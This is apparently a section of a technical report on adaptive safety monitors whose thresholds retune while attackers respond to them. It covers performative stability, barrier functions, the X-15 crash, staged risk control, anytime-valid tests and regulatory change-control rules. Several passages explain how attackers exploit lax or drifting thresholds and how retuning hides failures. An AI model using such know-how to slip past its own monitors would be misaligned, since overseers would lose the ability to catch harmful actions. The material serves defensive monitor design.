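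They write D(theta) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings theta. For a monitor, theta is the threshold, and D(theta) is the traffic that people send once that threshold is in force. Let L(a, D(b)) be the average loss of setting a on the data that setting b brings about. Two definitions follow:

- A setting s is *performatively stable* if no other setting a has a lower L(a, D(s)).
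- A setting s is *performatively optimal* if no other setting a has a lower L(a, D(a)).

A stable setting has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same setting. An optimal setting has the lowest loss of all settings when each is measured after people have responded to it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not have the lowest error. Their example can be restated with people. Suppose a model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + theta for everyone in group A and 1/2 - theta for everyone in group B. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so the true probability in group A is 1/2 + mu + epsilon × theta, with the signs reversed in group B. Each retraining replaces theta with mu + epsilon × theta, so theta settles at mu/(1 - epsilon), but the average squared error is lowest at mu/(1 - 2 epsilon).

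With mu = 0.2 and epsilon = 0.25, the stable value of theta is 0.267 and the optimal value is 0.4. At the optimal value, the model is biased, predicting 90% for group A when the true figure is 80%. Its squared error is still lower than at the stable value (0.170 against 0.179), because exaggerated predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Retraining to correct the bias would increase the error by moving theta from 0.4 to 0.3 and then toward 0.267.

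In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this second way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". If the event is a loan default, steering raises group A's default rate from 77% to 80%. So even the optimal setting only minimizes the chosen loss, which may have little to do with harm.

#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

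`epsilon < gamma / beta`

The three quantities are:

- epsilon, the sensitivity, which limits how far the data distribution moves when the settings move by one unit. (The measure of distance between distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.)
- gamma, the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the settings change
- beta, the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, as either the settings or the data change

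Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most epsilon × beta/gamma. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. The curvature of the loss brings successive models closer together, while people's responses move them apart. When the factor is below 1, the effect of the curvature is stronger.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when the data respond very weakly to the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, where 0 is a stable point but retraining from any other starting point alternates between 1 and -1 forever.

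They also give the best argument for trusting stable points. If the loss curves upward by at least gamma and changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2 L_z epsilon/gamma of every optimal one. When people hardly react, epsilon is small and the two nearly coincide. Neither theorem covers the monitor's update rule, because the quantile loss is two straight lines joined at a corner, with no curvature along the lines and a jump in slope at the corner.

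#### A monitor at the wrong stable point

Suppose an operator uses a different retuning method, and each month picks the threshold tau that would have minimized errors on last month's traffic, counting one miss as 100 false alarms. There are 10,000 harmless actions a day, with evenly spread scores. A share tau^2 of attacks scores below the threshold. Attackers prefer lax monitors, so they send 50 + 100 tau attacks a day.

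With N attacks a day, the daily cost is 100 N tau^2 + 10,000 (1 - tau), which is lowest at tau = 50/N. Each recalculation therefore turns the old threshold tau into 1/(1 + 2 tau). The process converges to 0.5, but a slightly stricter threshold would be better:

| Per day | Stable threshold, 0.5 | Optimal threshold, 0.434 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 93 |
| Misses | 25 | 17.6 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 5,657 |
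| Total cost | 7,500 | 7,419 |

A guarantee that the loss is nearly optimal doesn't imply that the harm is nearly minimal. The two thresholds' total losses differ by only about 1%, as one might hope from Perdomo and colleagues' second theorem, but the stricter threshold has 30% fewer misses.

The operator cannot see this in the data. When the threshold is 0.5, the best threshold for that month's traffic is also 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model. If the operator tried 0.434 for a month, attackers would send less, and the next recalculation would give 0.535, which is laxer than the original 0.5.

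Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that anyone can check stability with data from the deployed model alone, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. For a safety team, that could mean trying laxer thresholds on real attackers, which is a dangerous way to gather information. Trying stricter thresholds only adds false alarms, so an operator could reasonably test those, provided the automatic recalculation is off during the trial.

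If attackers respond more strongly, the same method may not settle. With 200 tau attacks a day, each recalculation turns tau into 0.25/tau. The threshold 0.5 is still stable, but a monitor that starts at 0.4 alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.625. It averages about 31 misses a day, compared with 25 at the stable threshold.

#### Online algorithms and the case with no stable point

A stable point need not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example from the original work on performative prediction in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. With squared error as the loss, retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

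Without the jump at 1/2, there would have to be a stable threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon asked in 1954 whether a public forecast can still come true after people react to it. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must match the outcome it produces, because a continuous curve across a square has to meet the diagonal. By the same argument, a monitor has at least one stable threshold if the right threshold changes continuously with the deployed one. That threshold may still be a bad one, just as a forecast of a bank run can come true by causing the run.

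Farina and Perdomo's main result removes the assumptions about how people respond. It applies to any deterministic online algorithm with low regret on bounded losses. Running the algorithm for T rounds and then randomly picking one of the T settings it used gives a mixture of settings. On average, this mixture is stable to within the regret per round, meaning that no single setting would have done better by more than that amount on the data the mixture produced. The result holds even if people respond abruptly, and an extension also allows them to respond to the whole history of deployed models.

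The result covers the monitor's update rule with steps proportional to 1/√t. The earlier regret bound for those steps implies that the mixture is stable to within about 0.015 after 10,000 rounds. In the example without a stable point, retraining on all past data instead of the latest data makes the predictions approach 1/2, the optimal setting, but every prediction is still wrong by about 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo present this as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops, and it is a strong result on that question. It does little to establish safety, because the comparison holds the data fixed. Stability in this sense corresponds to ordinary regret, and optimality to the policy regret of Arora and colleagues. If the loss counts misses, even the earlier monitor that started at 0.6 and attracted a permanent stream of uncatchable attacks as a result is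 perfectly stable. The next section covers methods that control the risk itself under such responses.

### Returning to a point and staying inside a set

Control engineers treat stability and safety as separate properties. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this to Leslie Lamport, who distinguished safety from liveness in computer programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. The paper classifies stability as a form of liveness, because a stable system eventually reaches its equilibrium. It defines safety as *forward invariance*, meaning that a system that starts inside the safe set always stays there.

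The monthly recalculation shows that stability doesn't imply safety. Suppose attackers send 50 + 100 tau attacks a day, as in the table, and every threshold up to 0.55 is tolerable. The stable threshold, 0.5, is inside the safe set. A monitor that starts at 0.35, also inside the set, then has the following thresholds:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.350 | 0.588 | 0.459 | 0.521 | 0.490 |

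The threshold leaves the safe set in the second month, when the monitor misses about 38 attacks a day, and then converges to 0.5. The cautious start caused this by discouraging attackers, so the first month's data made it look as if a lax threshold would miss few attacks.

A monitor can also be safe without being stable. If every threshold up to 0.4 is tolerable, a monitor whose threshold moves between 0.2 and 0.4 forever is always safe but never settles. In the false-alarm example, the stable point lies outside the safe set, so a monitor could start at a tolerable threshold and become unsafe by converging.

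#### Barrier functions

To prove forward invariance, engineers describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition for a smooth system with a smooth boundary. The system can never leave if h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. A control barrier function extends this to the interior by requiring that some available control action always achieves

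`(rate of change of h) ≥ -a(h)`

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The system may move toward the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Take a monitor whose thresholds are tolerable up to 0.6, so that h = 0.6 - tau, and let a(h) = 0.1h per round. At 0.5 the threshold may rise by at most 0.01 in the next round, and at 0.59 by at most 0.001, so it never passes 0.6. The ordinary update rule has no such brake, because the size of its upward steps doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

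Ames and colleagues prove that a controller satisfying this condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided that the controller and h are smooth enough and h has a nonzero slope along the boundary. The controller also draws the system back if noise or modeling errors push it out. Ames and colleagues show that the condition is no stricter than necessary, because if any controller can keep the system inside a bounded safe set of this kind, h satisfies the condition on that set.

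In one sense, stability does imply safety. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that if a whole set is asymptotically stable, so that trajectories near it stay near and converge to it, the set is also forward invariant. Proving that the safe set is asymptotically stable therefore proves safety, but proving this only for a point inside the set does not. A stability proof for a point can still help if it supplies a region that trajectories cannot leave, and that region contains the initial state and fits inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive in general, because it also means the system cannot leave any smaller such region around the point once it enters.

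An operator can easily enforce a boundary on a single threshold by capping it at 0.6, but knowing where the boundary belongs is much harder. The natural h for a monitor is the tolerable harm minus the true harm at each threshold, and the operator can't observe the true harm directly. The true harm also changes when attackers do, so a cap that was once safe may become unsafe. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) aims to enforce safety when the model of the system is uncertain, but it still starts from a safe set that the designer has specified. Operators facing new kinds of attack often can't specify such limits in advance, although aircraft designers usually can.

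### The X-15 crash of 1967

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had a self-adjusting controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of that aircraft on November 15, 1967, as the only fatal aerospace accident involving an adaptive flight control system.

The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error in the aircraft's motion. Raising the gain makes an aircraft more responsive, but raising it too far makes the aircraft oscillate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then held the size of the oscillation below a preset level. The monitor's update rule similarly loosens the threshold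 until misses appear and then holds them at a target rate, so both methods find a limit by operating close to it.

The controller worked well for years. According to NASA's report, it was highly reliable and improved handling, especially during reentry, when flight conditions changed most. Pilots also generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, according to the report, partly because the adaptive gain made up for the failure. Retuning can hide drift from a monitor's operator in the same way.

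On the controller's last flight, a series of failures came together. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The carrier aircraft releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:34:01 | The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reports a spin |
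| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The motion that began at 10:34:37 was a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself without dying out or growing indefinitely. A limit cycle can be stable in the mathematical sense, meaning that the system returns to it after small disturbances. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads from this fatal oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillation probably wouldn't have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. The controller had a known tendency to oscillate this way near its maximum gain.

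Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface that governs pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, fell into a spinning dive and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. They argue that this happened because the failure changed the aircraft so much that it no longer resembled the model used to design the controller, and no gain available to the controller was adequate.

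They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same failure and completed the maneuver. Its stability proof explicitly allows for lost effectiveness and for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a longer version of the analysis. The recovery is good evidence that stability theory can make an adaptive system safer when the proof's assumptions include the failure that occurs. A monitoring team could likewise check whether its convergence theorem still holds if outcome feedback stops arriving or the scoring model breaks.

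The simulation in the 2008 analysis doesn't support its broader claim that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with modern controllers. The simulation tested one kind of failure, relied on a sequence of events reconstructed from radio transcripts, and couldn't reproduce either the excessive wing rocking before the dive or Adams's recovery from the spin.

The crash is an imperfect parallel for a monitor because the MH-96 had no convergence theorem that could have misled anyone, and the MH-96 was only one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues also blame managers who didn't require testing of the experiment's motor, a confusing cockpit display, and ground controllers who had clear signs of malfunction but didn't abort the mission.

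The parallel does illustrate how little a good record can prove about rare failures. The aircraft had completed 64 flights before the accident. By the formula for clean audits, 64 flights without a loss justify 95% confidence only that the loss rate is below about 4.6% per flight.

Simulation might not have revealed the danger either. The engineer Jeb Orr warns that designers relying only on simulation "may not have found this case" (NASA, 2015). The investigators used describing function analysis, an older mathematical approximation that predicts when a control system with limits on its movement will oscillate. Replaying old logs through a self-retuning monitor has a similar weakness, because the logs contain only the traffic that people sent in response to earlier thresholds.

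## Guarantees that cover safety during the retuning

A limit theorem covers only the monitor's eventual behavior, so the operator must deal with any harm done before then. The designs in this section start at a threshold strict enough to be safe and relax it only when there is evidence that the next threshold will also be safe. Their theorems cover every stage of the retuning.

### Performative Risk Control

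Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, work out this idea for a single threshold when people respond to it. As the previous section showed, a threshold can be performatively stable in that situation and still be unsafe. Their procedure aims for a limit on the loss instead. (Their parameter rises as the rule gets stricter, so it corresponds to 1 - tau.)

The monitor starts at tau = 0, where it flags everything and the loss is zero. Under each threshold tau, the operator collects n outcomes and uses them to find the laxest new threshold tau' for which

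`(observed loss at tau') + c + g (tau' - tau) ≤ alpha`

The observed loss is the loss tau' would have had on the outcomes collected under tau. The confidence width c accounts for sampling error. The last term allows for people's response to the change, at a rate g that the operator chooses. If tau' is laxer than tau, the monitor switches to tau', and otherwise it keeps tau.

The proof needs a bound on how strongly people respond. Let s be the fastest rate at which the average loss of any fixed threshold can change as the deployed threshold moves. Then, unless the sample was misleading:

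- Once people have responded to tau', its true loss is at most s (tau' - tau) higher than it was before they responded.
- Before they responded, it was at most the observed loss plus c.
- The true loss is therefore at most alpha - (g - s)(tau' - tau), which is no more than alpha if g is at least s.

The procedure stops when a move would be shorter than a minimum step. Thresholds range from 0 to 1, so a minimum step of 0.05 allows at most 20 stages. The operator divides the total chance of failure, delta, by this maximum when setting c. With probability at least 1 - delta, every threshold the monitor uses is then within the limit. If the operator wants the final loss to be within a chosen slack of alpha, the minimum step has to be (slack - 2c)/(2g). The minimum step depends on c, and c depends on the minimum step through the maximum number of stages, so the operator has to solve for both before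 launch. If no solution exists, the monitor stays at its strictest setting.

The monthly recalculation in the previous section shows why the allowance matters. Attackers sent 50 + 100 tau attacks a day, and thresholds up to 0.55 were tolerable. At 0.55, misses make up 0.314% of all actions, so let that be alpha. For this population g = 0.01 is large enough. Starting from 0.35 as before, and ignoring sampling error, the thresholds are:

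| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.350 | 0.475 | 0.524 | 0.541 | 0.547 |

The allowance makes the steps shrink as the threshold nears 0.55, much as a barrier function requires. Without it, the second threshold would be 0.611, well outside the safe set.

The theorem's weak point is g. Li and colleagues acknowledge that s is usually unknown and suggest choosing g from knowledge of the field. That is plausible for loan applicants, whose habits a bank has watched for years, but much less so for an attacker who stays away until the threshold reaches 0.6 and then attacks, because a sudden jump has no finite rate of change.

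The theorem also requires independent outcomes from a population that has finished responding to the current threshold and doesn't otherwise drift. The operator also needs the true outcomes of actions that passed. At the strictest setting reviewers see every action, but after the threshold is first relaxed, getting these outcomes takes random audits.

### What the first relaxation costs

Suppose alpha is 1% and the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure over at most 20 stages, or 0.0025 per stage. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, gives a one-sided width of

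`c = √(ln(1/0.0025) / (2n))`

Even if the sample contains no misses, c has to fall below 1% before the monitor can relax at all, which takes about 30,000 outcomes. Li and colleagues use a two-sided version, which raises the figure to about 33,400. Their stopping rule requires a slack of more than 2c, so keeping the slack no larger than alpha takes about 134,000 outcomes.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more outcomes than necessary here because it allows for as much variation as in a series of coin tosses, while an indicator that is nearly always 0 varies very little. An exact binomial calculation, like the earlier one for clean audits, accounts for this and requires only 597 outcomes if none is a miss, or 818 if one is.

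Even with 597 clean outcomes, statistical uncertainty takes up the whole 1% limit and leaves no room for people's response. Reserving half of the limit for that response takes about 1,200 clean outcomes. If alpha is the share of harmful actions missed, each outcome must come from a harmful action. When one action in a thousand is harmful, collecting 597 of them takes about 600,000 actions, or 600 days at 1,000 actions a day, and reviewers have to read every action. Staged attacks would be quicker to collect, but they don't come from the population that the theorem covers.

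### The credit-default experiment

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit-scoring dataset. A classifier estimated each applicant's chance of serious delinquency. Applicants who scored below the threshold got automatic approval, and the rest went to a human reviewer, so the setup closely resembles a safety monitor. The loss was the share of all applicants who both got automatic approval and later became delinquent.

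In the simulated response, every applicant who could get under the threshold by lowering their score by 0.3 did so. With 2,000 outcomes per stage, a loss limit of 0.3 and a 10% chance of failure, the procedure kept the loss within the limit whenever g was at least the sensitivity, which was found to be at most 1.38. Larger values of g gave smaller steps and longer runs. The final loss also stayed within the limit at g = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so the allowance was more cautious than this population required.

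The limit was very loose by the standards of safety monitoring. Half of the applicants in the balanced dataset were delinquent, so a loss of 0.3 means that 60% of the delinquent applicants got through. The confidence width relied on a central limit theorem approximation, which works well at an error rate of 30% but can be badly off when misses are rare. The experiment is good evidence that the staged procedure works as designed, but it doesn't show that the procedure would be practical at a 1% target.

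A second version of the theorem accounts for severity by limiting the average of the worst 10% of losses, which keeps many harmless outcomes from obscuring a few disasters. The allowance g has to be ten times as large, because the entire effect of people's response may fall on that worst tenth. In a test where 6.4% of applicants were delinquent and each delinquency had a random cost, Li and colleagues needed 10,000 outcomes per stage for a limit of 0.25.

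### Three designs from robotics and medicine

Engineers who build robots and patient monitors face a similar problem, and three recent designs show how much the word "guarantee" can vary.

A safety filter lets a task controller drive a machine until an action looks unsafe, then hands over to a more cautious controller. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the handover point with the rule of Gibbs and Candès. Their theorem applies the same long-run average bound to the share of steps in which the safety value falls below its predicted lower limit. The safety value is a learned estimate, so the theorem doesn't limit actual collisions, and Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee.

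In simulation, the filter was much safer than the theorem guarantees. A simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. By the learned estimate, it was in an unsafe state for about 287 steps per run with no filter, 140 with a fixed handover point and 20 with the adaptive one at a 10% target. But the car reached far fewer goals with either filter, averaging 1.2 per run with the fixed one and 0.8 with the adaptive one, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

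Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove something closer to Performative Risk Control. A self-driving car keeps a safety radius around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives. The car starts with a very large radius r. After each episode, which consists of many runs under one driving plan, the method computes the radius q that would have been large enough for nearly all of those runs. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

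`(q + k r) / (1 + k)`

where k measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back, through the car's plan and the pedestrian's reaction, into the radius needed. In a second case study, with quadcopters, k was 0.6, r was 8 meters and q was about 1.31 meters, so the next radius was 3.82 meters.

With a valid value of k below 1, each new plan keeps the chance of an unsafe run at or below alpha, provided that the calibration data weren't misleading. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only when k is below 1/3, because with stronger feedback an error in one episode can grow in the next. A designer whose k is at least 1/3 but below 1 therefore has the safety guarantee without the convergence guarantee. The quadcopter study didn't meet the convergence condition, but its radius still settled near 1 meter.

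In the car study, the pedestrian consistently stayed within the radius in at least 90% of runs, which was the target. When the method recalibrated without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction, that share fell to nearly zero in the early episodes. The quadcopter study is weaker evidence because none of the four methods it compared had any collisions.

The chance of misleading calibration data was 5% in each episode, and these chances add up, so after 20 episodes the theorem no longer guarantees that every episode was safe. Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing one error budget among all the stages. The theorem's method also corrects for sample size with a Hoeffding-type term, and at a 1% target it would need about 15,000 runs per episode before it could set a finite radius.

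*Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) relies on starting beliefs instead of a confidence width. Patients whose health is at or below a threshold get intensive monitoring, so here a higher threshold is safer. The algorithm estimates how often patients improve under each kind of monitoring and what each kind costs, then recalculates the best threshold at regular intervals. Its starting estimates deliberately favor intensive monitoring and carry the weight of n_0 imaginary observations.

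If those starting estimates really do err on the safe side, and n_0 is large enough, then with high probability the threshold is never laxer than the optimal one. It also converges to the optimal one almost surely. Tamizholi and colleagues counted how many of 100 simulated runs broke the first promise at least once:

| Weight of the starting estimates, n_0 | Runs with a threshold laxer than the optimum |
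|---|---|
| 10 | 82 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 25 |
| 500 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Most violations were small. At a weight of 100, only one run went more than one health level below the optimum. But the optimum minimizes a total cost that weighs the burden of monitoring against the cost of a medical crisis. If someone sets the cost of a crisis too low, a threshold can satisfy the theorem and still be dangerous.

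The four designs differ most in what the operator has to know beforehand:

| Design | What the theorem limits | What the operator must know | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huriot and colleagues | Long-run share of steps below a predicted safety value | Nothing about the data | None proved for the handover point |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Chance of an unsafe run in each episode | A safe starting radius and the strength of the reaction | Yes, if k is below 1/3 |
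| Tamizholi and colleagues | Chance of ever being laxer than the cost optimum | Starting estimates that err on the safe side | Almost surely |
| Li and colleagues | Chance that the average loss ever exceeds alpha | A safe starting threshold and the strength of the reaction | Stops after a limited number of stages |

Huriot and colleagues make the weakest assumptions and prove the least about safety. The other three rule out many unsafe paths, but only if their assumptions about the world are correct. Data collected at the strictest setting can't confirm how people will behave at a laxer one.

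### Tests that an operator can check at any time

Li et al. and Mirzaeedodangeh et al. collect a batch of outcomes before deciding. An operator watching a live system would rather act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary statistical test every day is unreliable, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined.

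Such a test works like a series of bets. Suppose the operator claims that at most 1% of the actions that pass are misses. A skeptic starts with one dollar and bets on the result of each random audit. The skeptic's money triples if the audit finds a miss and shrinks by about 2% if it doesn't. These bets are fair if the miss rate is exactly 1%, and the skeptic loses on average if the rate is lower, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

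*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, makes this precise. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/delta dollars is at most delta. If the skeptic stops betting once the money reaches that amount, the average final amount can't exceed the starting dollar, because the bets are fair or losing. A chance above delta of reaching 1/delta dollars would push that average above one dollar. With delta = 5%, the operator raises an alarm at $20.

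The argument uses only the chance of a miss in the next audited action, given the past. It therefore holds even when the threshold moves, attacks arrive in campaigns, or an opponent reacts to earlier decisions. The test suits a self-retuning monitor, whose own adjustments would invalidate many simpler tests.

Detection still takes time. If the true miss rate rises to 3%, the skeptic needs about 230 to 310 audits on average to reach $20. When auditors examine 5% of the actions that pass, about 140 to 190 misses get through before the alarm.

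The operator can use the same method to decide when to relax the threshold. This time the skeptic bets against the claim that a candidate threshold misses at least 1% of actions. Each clean outcome multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a single miss reduces it to zero. After 597 clean outcomes, the money reaches $400, which corresponds to a failure chance of 0.0025. The exact binomial calculation also requires 597, but here the operator can check the result after every outcome without needing a larger sample. A more cautious bet would survive a miss but take longer to reach $400.

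### An outer test that can stop the adaptive part

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to check a safety proof while the machine is running. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is then at most B's starting value. But when a neural network learns B from data, B may rise on average in conditions missing from the training data.

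The test therefore bets on rises in B:

`M_{t+1} = M_t (1 + b_t (B_{t+1} - B_t))`

M is the skeptic's money. The stake b_t depends only on the past, and a cap of 1/B_t prevents M from becoming negative. The certificate and the controller can change only between runs of the machine. The outer test can therefore stop the machine without being affected by what the machine learns during a run.

With a valid certificate and a 5% limit on false alarms, the highest alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%. With two invalid certificates, about 80% of starting states had alarm rates above the limit. One of the invalid certificates was harmless, since no runs left the safe set, even though 47% set off the alarm (at a slower setting). An alarm means that the safety proof is no longer supported, but the system may still be safe.

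Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model, in 180 runs with deliberate faults such as rotated commands or a steady push on the hand. Each alarm locked the arm's joints.

| Setting | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | None needed | 46.1% |
| Alarm level constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Alarm level lower early in the run | about 27% | 10.6% |

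The best result in the table thus comes from a setting that gives up the original 10% limit. No fault-free run raised an alarm, so the extra risk may have been worth it. In some runs the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. With the stop, the share of completed tasks also fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not how many dangerous runs go undetected. The test also restarts with each run, so with a 10% limit and 100 runs a day, false stops could average ten a day. Cao and colleagues point out that an operator can spread one error budget over all runs, for instance by halving the allowed chance of a false alarm with each run, but later alarms then need much stronger evidence.

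A monitoring team could build a similar outer layer around a self-retuning threshold. The team would set the highest allowed threshold, the audit rate and the alarm level in advance, and the update rule would not be able to change them. After an alarm, the monitor would return to a strict threshold and stop retuning until someone had found the cause. The false-alarm cap that Kloft and Laskov studied for poisoned detectors works much the same way.

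### Small updates that add up

An outer test also needs a fixed standard. Suppose a company replaces its monitor every month and accepts any new version that raises fewer false alarms than the last, as long as the share of harmful actions it catches falls by no more than one percentage point. Losses that each seem a fair exchange can add up, so a monitor that began by catching 95% of harmful actions may catch only 83% a year later.

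Drug regulators call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in medical software and compares two simple policies. One tests each update against the version currently in use, which encourages improvement but lets small losses accumulate. The other tests each update against the original version, which holds every update to the same standard but allows a much-improved product to decline almost to its original performance.

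Neither policy controls errors over many tests. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable update, a company that submits 60 such updates has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the tests are independent. Software companies can submit updates far more often than drug companies can, so 60 tests is a realistic number.

Feng and colleagues found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without error control. They designed two policies that limit the total chance of a bad approval over time, partly through *alpha-investing*, in which each test uses part of an error budget and successful approvals replenish it. These policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simpler policies approved.

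Both new policies assume that the patient population stays the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), allows limited drift and lets the software abstain for a fixed penalty. For a monitor, abstaining would mean sending the action to a reviewer. The average risk then stays below the penalty plus a small margin, provided that a correctly labeled sample arrives in every period. Feng argues that regret bounds alone are inadequate for regulation because even the best available sequence of updates may be poor. The new bound limits risk in absolute terms, but still only on average over time.

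The monitor's update rule can produce bio-creep without any new software, because each round without incident loosens the threshold by an amount too small for anyone to bother reviewing. Performative Risk Control avoids this by requiring every stage to meet the same alpha, however small the change from the previous threshold.

### Limits that regulators ask for in advance

Regulators of medical devices traditionally didn't allow software to adapt on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved "locked" algorithms and reviewed significant changes separately. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative that the FDA proposed in 2019. A manufacturer would state in advance which changes it expected to make and how it would check them, and could then make those changes without a new review. The proposal didn't specify what a good check would be, and Feng and colleagues designed their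 approval policies to fill that gap.

Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022, calling them *predetermined change control plans*. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission. For a self-retuning medical alarm, a plan could state the permitted range of thresholds, the evidence required before each relaxation and the conditions for reversing it. The FDA expects manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a method for controlling errors over a long series of updates. If reviewers didn't notice the problem, a plan that compared each version only with its predecessor could still permit bio-creep.

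Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The weekly recalibration described earlier created such a loop because it used only the harmful actions that the monitor itself had flagged. The same paragraph lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and an outer test that restores a strict threshold would be such a plan.

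Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit on risk and requires no convergence theorem, so a provider has to argue that its measures are sufficient. Article 43(4) resembles the American approach. If a provider specified a change in advance and the original conformity assessment covered it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. Whether these rules cover a particular safety monitor depends on its use, since the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose.
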